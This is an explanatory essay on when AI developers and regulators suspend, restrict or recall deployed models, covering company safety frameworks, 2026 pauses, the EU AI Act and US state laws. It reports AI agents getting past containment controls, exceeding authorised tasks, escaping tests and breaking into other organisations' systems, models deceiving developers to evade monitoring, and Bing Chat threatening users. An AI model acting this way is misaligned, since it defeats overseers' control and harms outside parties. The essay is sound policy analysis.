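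The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change to its policy before it broke the old promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that abandoning them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He asks why anyone else would keep such a promise if Anthropic won't. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks making the specific commitments was a mistake. In a second post, thezvi expects the new policy to influence Anthropic somewhat but describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

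Promises that depend on competitors could in principle help companies to stop together. If every developer adopted the second promise in the table, each would have to maintain strong safeguards as long as all of them had such safeguards and could show it. But if none of them did, no developer's condition would be met and all could continue without breaking a promise, so one developer would have to make its safeguards visibly strong first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in such demonstrations.

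The argument about competitors is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If several companies sell models that can help design a weapon, withdrawing one of them may prevent little harm. But if a model deceives its users or breaks out of its developer's controls, shutting it down ends the danger from that model whatever competitors do. Version 3.4 doesn't separate these cases, though a company could reasonably make its response depend on its rivals in the first and still promise unconditionally to suspend the model in the second.

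### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Developers' promises about highly capable models became more than hypothetical in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

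Under the policy, a company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes *or expects* AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate squares a year's gain. If computing power and algorithms together would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, twice the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

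The measurement was close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97, which in the example above would be a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

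A trigger that can fire on a forecast has an advantage here, because by the time test results show a faster trend, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic redacted METR's account of its predictions for future models, and the filing doesn't identify those models or give their expected dates.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which other AI systems would scan for suspicious activity by people or models. It doesn't require the company to stop anything, and a delay is mandatory only in the first two situations described in the appendix.

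It isn't clear that either applies. The appendix's test is whether Anthropic has built, or will imminently build, a highly capable model, whereas the filing was about the company's rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Even if a future model meets it, Anthropic would still need clear evidence that its competitors were well behind, or strong evidence that they were all careful.

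### What other developers have written

The 2025 editions of other companies' frameworks also deal mostly with decisions before launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set "High" and "Critical" levels for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and required safeguards at each. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The group could handle a case urgently if a severe risk developed quickly.

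That framework required OpenAI to reassess an existing model if the company significantly changed the conditions of its deployment, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. The raised prompt limit in the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues might have triggered a reassessment, provided that staff considered it a significant change.

OpenAI's framework also allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's version is stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's requirements applied by default, while Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it has evidence about its competitors.

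Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model's risks were acceptable, before general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. A corporate governance body had to approve the safety case. After launch, the company would update the safety case and might update the safeguards. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

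xAI wrote more directly about models in use. Its framework of August 2025 provided that the company *may* temporarily shut a system down completely if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. It could also block the accounts involved. This is a clear description of a suspension, but the word "may" leaves the company free not to act. Microsoft made a firmer promise in February 2025, to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce.

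Under its framework from the same month, Meta would stop developing a model at the highest risk level and withhold release of one at the second-highest. Such promises matter more for a company that publishes weights, as Meta did with Llama, but they don't help if a danger is discovered after release.

None of these passages sets a deadline for restricting a model, and the companies wrote the frameworks themselves and can change them.

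### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, so their written commitments can be compared with their actions. Only some of these decisions affected a model already in use.

| Decision | What it affected | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends a model built for long tasks (disclosed in July) | Use by the company's own staff | The model had got around security restrictions |
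| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models (September) | Training, evaluation and use with tools | An agent in training had got past controls meant to keep it offline |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A planned release | The model exceeded its authorised tasks in tests |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (announced 30 November) | Future releases | Safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough |
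| Anthropic delays its next model (announced 30 November) | The first stage of training | A precaution, with no incident behind it |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait (announced 30 November) | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | To slow AI's improvement of itself |

The July suspension is the clearest case of a company taking a model away from people who were using it. The September halt was also partly a suspension. The other four decisions postponed something that had not yet begun.

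None of the stated reasons refers to a written threshold. OpenAI acted on what its models had done, but the levels in its 2025 framework measured what a model was able to do. An agent can bypass a network control without having any new dangerous ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the shelving of Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so staff objections can matter even when staff have no formal right to stop a model.

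KTVU also lists several cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems, at least three of them during tests. A framework that checks a model mainly before it reaches customers may apply too late to prevent such incidents. Developers would do better to also set triggers based on conduct, such as unauthorised access to another system, and apply them from the first time a model can use tools.

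Anthropic's decisions were more deliberate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei moved the start of training from November to January and promised a longer delay if security had not improved enough by then. The company reported that the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't show how serious they were. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

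The 14-day wait is the closest of these measures to a written rule. It applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to prove that a particular one is dangerous. It limits only one use, and people could presumably use the model for other work in the meantime. Amodei, whose company adopted the 14-day wait, recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times mentions no test that a model must pass before the 14 days are up. The wait gives evaluators time to find a problem, but someone still needs the authority to extend it if they do.

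The announcement came 20 days after the filing about automated research, and the delay in training addresses the same danger. But The Straits Times doesn't report that Amodei invoked the threshold, and he described the delay as something the company "undertook proactively".

Anthropic did not withdraw its existing models, and Scripps News notes that the company had continued to release new ones in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. In the main text of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the appendix, that statement doesn't depend on competitors, but he doesn't describe what evidence would convince the company.

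In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to the premise that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small, and observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The pauses show that both companies will give up some revenue and speed without a written rule requiring it. They are weaker evidence about withdrawal, because only OpenAI took a model away from its users, and the one clear case involved its own staff. Neither company has voluntarily suspended a major public model with millions of paying customers over a catastrophic risk. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone only after the government ordered it to.

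## What the law requires and what authorities may order

The order that took Fable 5 offline relied on export-control law, which was not written for chatbots. Laws written for AI cover three separate things: a *duty to report* an incident to an authority, a *duty to correct* the model or system, and an authority's *power to order* a withdrawal. A law can contain one of these without the others, so a developer might report a dangerous model on time and then lawfully leave it running.

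### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for *high-risk AI systems*. These include systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The *provider* is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". This duty applies without proof of harm, and the provider can disable the system without first trying to repair it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate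 the causes and inform the authorities. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

The Act uses *withdrawal* and *recall* differently from everyday speech. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), *withdrawal* means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. A *recall* means taking a system away from organisations that already have it, including by disabling it. Switching off a chatbot for its existing business customers would therefore count as a recall.

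The duty to report is in Article 73. A *serious incident* is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider (or, in some cases, the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident:

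- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

The first report may be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Its investigators must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. They don't need permission, so this shouldn't delay an emergency rollback. Once an authority has the report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. EU product law requires the authority to ensure a withdrawal or recall if nothing else would remove a serious risk. The Act mostly leaves fines for late reports to each member state.

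Article 79 gives national authorities a power to order withdrawal, which they use in steps:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it doesn't comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can't be longer than 15 working days.
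3. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority itself bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country. It notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. If somebody objects, the Commission decides.

The deadline of 15 working days applies only to the company, because the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. Article 82 also lets the authority require the provider to remove the risk when a high-risk system complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

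### General-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, such as Claude and GPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses *systemic risk*, the potential to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

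The Act has no equivalent of Article 20 for models. The duty to mitigate systemic risk could oblige a provider to take a model offline if nothing else would work, but the Act doesn't specify when this would be necessary or how quickly the provider must act.

The Commission can act if the provider doesn't. It can demand information under Article 91 and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may then request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

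- steps to comply with the Act's general duties for such models, such as documentation
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The condition about serious concern applies only to mitigation. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a recall on weaker evidence than it would need to request a mitigation such as a filter. A court would probably reject that reading, since EU authorities must act proportionately, but the wording could still permit an early recall in an emergency.

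Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request, even though the word "request" sounds optional. The fine can be up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends the procedural rights in EU product law to these providers. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

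#### The product built on the model

Most people use a model through a product such as a chatbot, which the Act treats as an AI system separate from the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority and can order a withdrawal or recall.

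The AI Office can also fine the company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including reporting duties missing from the Act's general list of fines. If the company ignores an order, it can add a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 provides no daily penalty for models. The AI Office therefore has stronger powers over ChatGPT as a product than over the GPT model inside it, but it can use them only if the product breaks a rule that applies to systems.

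A national authority that suspects such a product of breaking the Act may ask the AI Office to assess the case. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Omnibus sets no shorter limit for emergencies, although the AI Office may reply sooner.

### What applies now and what the Omnibus postponed

| Rule | What it provides | Time allowed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
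| Article 20 | Duty to correct a high-risk system | Immediately | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 73 | Duty to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 79 | National power to order correction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 15 working days for the company to act | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55 | Duty to mitigate systemic risks of models and report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" for reports | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
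| Article 93 | Commission's power to request measures, including a recall | None set | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed Article 20 along with the other main duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. It did not postpone Article 73, but that article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed too, so probably no one could break it before December 2027. Article 79 covers any AI system, but an authority has to find a breach of the Act before it can order a correction. For now, that would mainly be a breach of the Act's bans or transparency rules.

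A high-risk system put on the market before the new dates comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider could therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring tool for years without any duty under Article 20 to correct it.

One new duty to correct already applies. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. According to a recital, those safeguards must include correcting observed or reported misuse, such as ways around them. A provider that ignored a known jailbreak of its image generator might therefore be selling a banned system,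 for which the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The sexualised images that users made with Grok would have been an obvious case.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not define "without undue delay" for general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap for companies that sign it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. Companies can use the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, but it is not binding law. A recital of the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

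| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time allowed for reporting an incident starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach doesn't depend on what a thief later does with stolen weights.

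The Code also contains the closest thing in EU rules to a duty to correct a dangerous model. A company must define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It may continue to develop, offer or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it is foreseeable that they soon won't be, the company must take appropriate measures before continuing. These include adding safeguards and, "as necessary", restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must then reassess the risks.

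This rule covers models in use and applies before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is that the company decides what is acceptable and has no fixed deadline for reassessing a model when new evidence arrives. The AI Office can challenge the result under the Act, but it first has to learn that something has changed. The Code therefore requires the company to update its model report to the AI Office within a "reasonable" time if its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds.

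### Three American states

No US federal law sets general rules for withdrawing AI models, but three states have passed laws about the most advanced ones.

#### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

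- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

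Only the last of these can occur without a victim. Some summaries of the law are misleading on this point. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* includes conduct that "materially risks" death, while Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists only three kinds of incident.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

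Section 22757.13, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis for the California State Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident itself. A developer may not discover an incident until months later, so the two deadlines could be far apart. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

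Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the law firm Sidley's digest of the bill. The state can share developers' reports with other agencies and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 does not require developers to correct a model, and it does not give any official the power to order one taken offline. The attorney general might seek a court order under a more general law, such as the one on unfair business practices. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

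SB 53 makes some of a company's own promises enforceable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. If a company wrote a rule for withdrawing a system into its framework, it would be legally required to follow that rule. The company could still change the framework if it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

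Only these large developers can be fined, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act instead follows California in requiring companies to disclose information, and its key definitions are closer to California's. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* counts the 72 hours from when the developer identifies the incident. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible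 Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, must explain why the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Some duties start a year later. Developers must again report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Accounts differ on who receives the urgent report, so a cautious developer would notify every recipient they name. Illinois Senate Democrats name the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, whereas a handout by the software distributor Carahsoft names law enforcement or a public safety authority.

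In both states, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. The New York State Senate's list of sections in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) covers transparency, reporting, disclosure and violations, but includes no section on taking a model out of service. Summaries of the Illinois law don't mention a power to order this either.

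Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers offer the same models throughout the country. If so, most large developers will in practice have to prepare to meet the 72-hour deadline rather than the 15-day one.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, combine all three kinds of rule. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for something illegal, the provider must warn them, restrict their access, or suspend or end their service, and then keep records and report the case.

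Article 21 lets authorities punish violations under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws don't specify a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Under Article 20, they can also arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which could include blocking them.

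These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed, so a provider would have to act on an illegal weapon recipe as soon as it discovered one. But the same article covers banned political speech, so a service could face suspension for its model's output about the government even if nobody was in danger. The Measures don't apply to models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in mainland China.

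### One dangerous model in two jurisdictions

A hypothetical case shows how the EU and Californian rules would apply. On a Monday, a tester at a large American company finds a jailbreak that makes its hosted model give detailed help with modifying a dangerous virus. Logs show that several unidentified users have already received similar answers, but there are no known victims. The company offers the model in the EU and California and has signed the Code of Practice. The EU classifies the model as posing systemic risk.

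| Day | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The company must reassess the risk under the Code. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must take measures before continuing, which may include a recall. It need not file an incident report, because nothing has yet led to harm. | There is no critical safety incident, so the company need not report anything. It must take any steps that its own framework requires in this situation. |
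| 2 | No fixed deadline applies. | The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents. |
| 8 | A newspaper reports the jailbreak. The AI Office demands information and tells the company that it is considering a request to restrict the model. In an urgent case, the Commission could make the request that day. | State officials can ask questions, but SB 53 doesn't let them restrict the model. |
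| 16 | The company still need not file an incident report. | The 15-day deadline would expire today if this were a critical safety incident. |
| 22 | The company has had ten working days to respond. The Commission can now request a restriction or recall, with a fine if the company ignores it. | The position is unchanged. |

The company could report voluntarily at any point, and a responsible one would also restrict the model on the first day. In Europe, it would also have to update its report on the model within a reasonable time. But no rule in either place sets a deadline for taking the model offline. If the company decided that the risk was still acceptable, the Commission would be the first outside body able to overrule it. In this scenario, the Commission learned of the jailbreak from a newspaper a week later.

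Now suppose that on day 10 investigators tell the company that someone has died after a user followed the model's instructions. Under the Code, the company has until day 20 to report the death to the AI Office. It is less clear whether the company must report it in California. The death would have to be harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialised, but the definition of that risk refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This could mean that a single death doesn't count, or that it does because the danger was of the listed kind and the death resulted from it. If it does count, the company has until day 25 to report it, or day 11 if more people are in imminent danger.

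If the same case happened after 1 January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws would set a shorter deadline for reporting the death. They probably wouldn't resolve this question, though, because both states modelled their laws on California's.

### How authorities have used their powers

In March 2023, before the AI Act became law, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes that the authority had demanded. The authority acted under privacy law, which can stop a service quickly but deals with personal data, not with whether a model is dangerous.

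The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

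In October the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had met the Commission's panel of scientific experts a few days before the article was published.

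The Act may not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The article contains no exception for escapes. It excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in. The Commission's case is stronger if the model was already on sale in the EU. The provider then had a duty to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, and a test that went wrong would be evidence about how well it had done so.

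In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not restrict either company's models. The Commission had not publicly asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93.

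## Whether conditions for action become a pretext for delay

Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether the conditions for restricting a model have been met. A company that would rather not act can say they haven't been met, and outsiders often can't check. Critics therefore suspect that such conditions give companies an excuse to wait.

### Pretext, investigation and slowness

A *pretext* is a stated reason that hides the real one. Suppose a company says it is leaving a model in service because the evidence hasn't reached its threshold. The threshold is a real reason for waiting if the company would restrict the model once the evidence reached it, and a pretext if the company would instead find another unmet condition because its real concern is revenue.

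A company can also justify waiting for an investigation if the result could change its decision and would be valuable enough to outweigh the harm the model may do in the meantime. Three days spent checking whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new could meet this standard, particularly if a filter is in place. An investigation doesn't meet it if the company would keep the model running regardless of the result.

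*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions that together justify acting before anyone confirms harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences.

Many delays are accidental. A report goes to the wrong mailbox, or two teams each assume the other is handling it. More staff and clearer procedures would fix that, but they wouldn't stop a company that wanted an excuse to delay.

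These explanations can be hard to tell apart, even for the people involved. A manager whose bonus depends on a product may interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour without lying. The difference matters to a court deciding whether to punish deception, but users face the same danger either way.

### Why a developer might find its own conditions unmet

The suspicion rests on an argument with three premises:

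1. The party that judges whether the conditions are met loses by acting.
2. The same party controls the evidence.
3. Nothing penalises it for waiting.

If all three are true, that party will tend to find the conditions unmet even when a neutral judge would find them met.

The earlier numerical example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suspension cost $2 million a day against $50 million of possible harm, so it made sense at any probability above 4 percent. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, would compare the $2 million with $5 million and wait until the probability reached 40 percent. If it expected to pay for less than 4 percent of the harm, suspension would not be in its financial interest even if the hazard were certain.

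#### Does the judge lose by acting?

Whether conditions for action become a pretext for delay depends on how much the measure costs. Withdrawing a flagship model is expensive, but blocking a few accounts costs almost nothing. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 was also fairly cheap, because the company still had the previous version.

Companies also sometimes accept a loss. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU. Eleven days later, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. New shareholders presumably want growth, so the decision is evidence against the idea that developers always put revenue first. However, the delay did not take any product off sale.

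#### Does the judge control the evidence?

Conditions for action largely do become a pretext for delay when they depend on evidence from private conversations. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI refused to show provincial officials its chatbot's conversations with the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province's privacy commissioner then ordered the company to produce documents, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI challenged the order in court. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that when victims' families sued in California, OpenAI asked the judge to keep the chat records sealed.

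That control has limits. On 3 December 2026 the judge ordered the company to make the conversations public, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making explosives (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The order came almost ten months after the shooting, far too late to help anyone deciding whether to act.

Outsiders can sometimes find the evidence themselves when a model affects other people's systems. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Transluce, a research lab, found attempts by AI agents to hack US and Canadian government websites. It couldn't confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, but a developer could settle that question much more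 easily with its own logs.

#### Does waiting cost nothing?

Few laws set a deadline for restricting a model, but lawsuits can be costly. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports 41 suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The plaintiffs include the province and the local school district.

However, people usually sue after a disaster, so a company that waits and gets lucky pays nothing. If nine out of ten delays end harmlessly, a manager may reasonably expect the next one to end harmlessly too. Courts may also decide that the company had no duty to act. The premise is therefore too strong, but it is probably true that a shutdown brings a certain and immediate loss, while the penalty for waiting is uncertain and comes later.

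### What can be said for written conditions

Even if the argument is right about companies' incentives, abolishing written conditions wouldn't necessarily help. Without them, a developer can leave a dangerous model running and say that it used its judgement, and outsiders have nothing to compare the decision with. A company that has published a threshold has to act when it is reached, explain why it didn't, or change the threshold publicly.

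This defence works only if the condition is specific enough to test and outsiders can get the measurements. Phrases such as "significant uplift" and Anthropic's "strongly consider" are too vague to test.

Prepared criteria can also make decisions faster. Without them, the people on duty must work out during the incident what counts as serious, who can decide and what customers would lose. But criteria can speed up a refusal to act just as easily. A manager who can point to a missing element and write "not met" may end a discussion that would otherwise have continued.

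A hasty withdrawal would also hurt some users, so a company that demands good evidence first may be protecting them as well as its revenue. The fact that withdrawal would lose the company money therefore doesn't by itself show that a condition is a pretext. Refusing even a mild measure that left those users connected would be more suspicious.

### Calls for more evidence

The same dispute arises in AI legislation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating makes evidence harder to obtain.

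Casper and colleagues base part of their case on the history of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which delayed regulation for years by funding favourable research and insisting that the science was unsettled. To show how similar the arguments sound, they print three unattributed statements and ask readers to guess the speakers: a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a scientist arguing against action on climate change in 1990, and a group of US representatives opposing an AI bill in 2024. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

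They also argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on their cause. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure, and a good record can mislead when a disaster has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

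Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to keep records. They accept that limited understanding can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence.

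They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, monitoring reports after deployment, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to document any procedures for shutting a model down. When they surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025, none fully required developers to document shutdown procedures. The EU required it in part, and Brazil had proposed it.

Casper and colleagues' distinction gives a fairly clear answer for deployed models. A withdrawal limits what a developer may do, so doubts about the evidence may justify postponing it, but they can't justify failing to keep logs, warn the people affected or look for further cases. A company that says it needs more evidence but does nothing to collect any is using the argument as a pretext for delay, as they fear.

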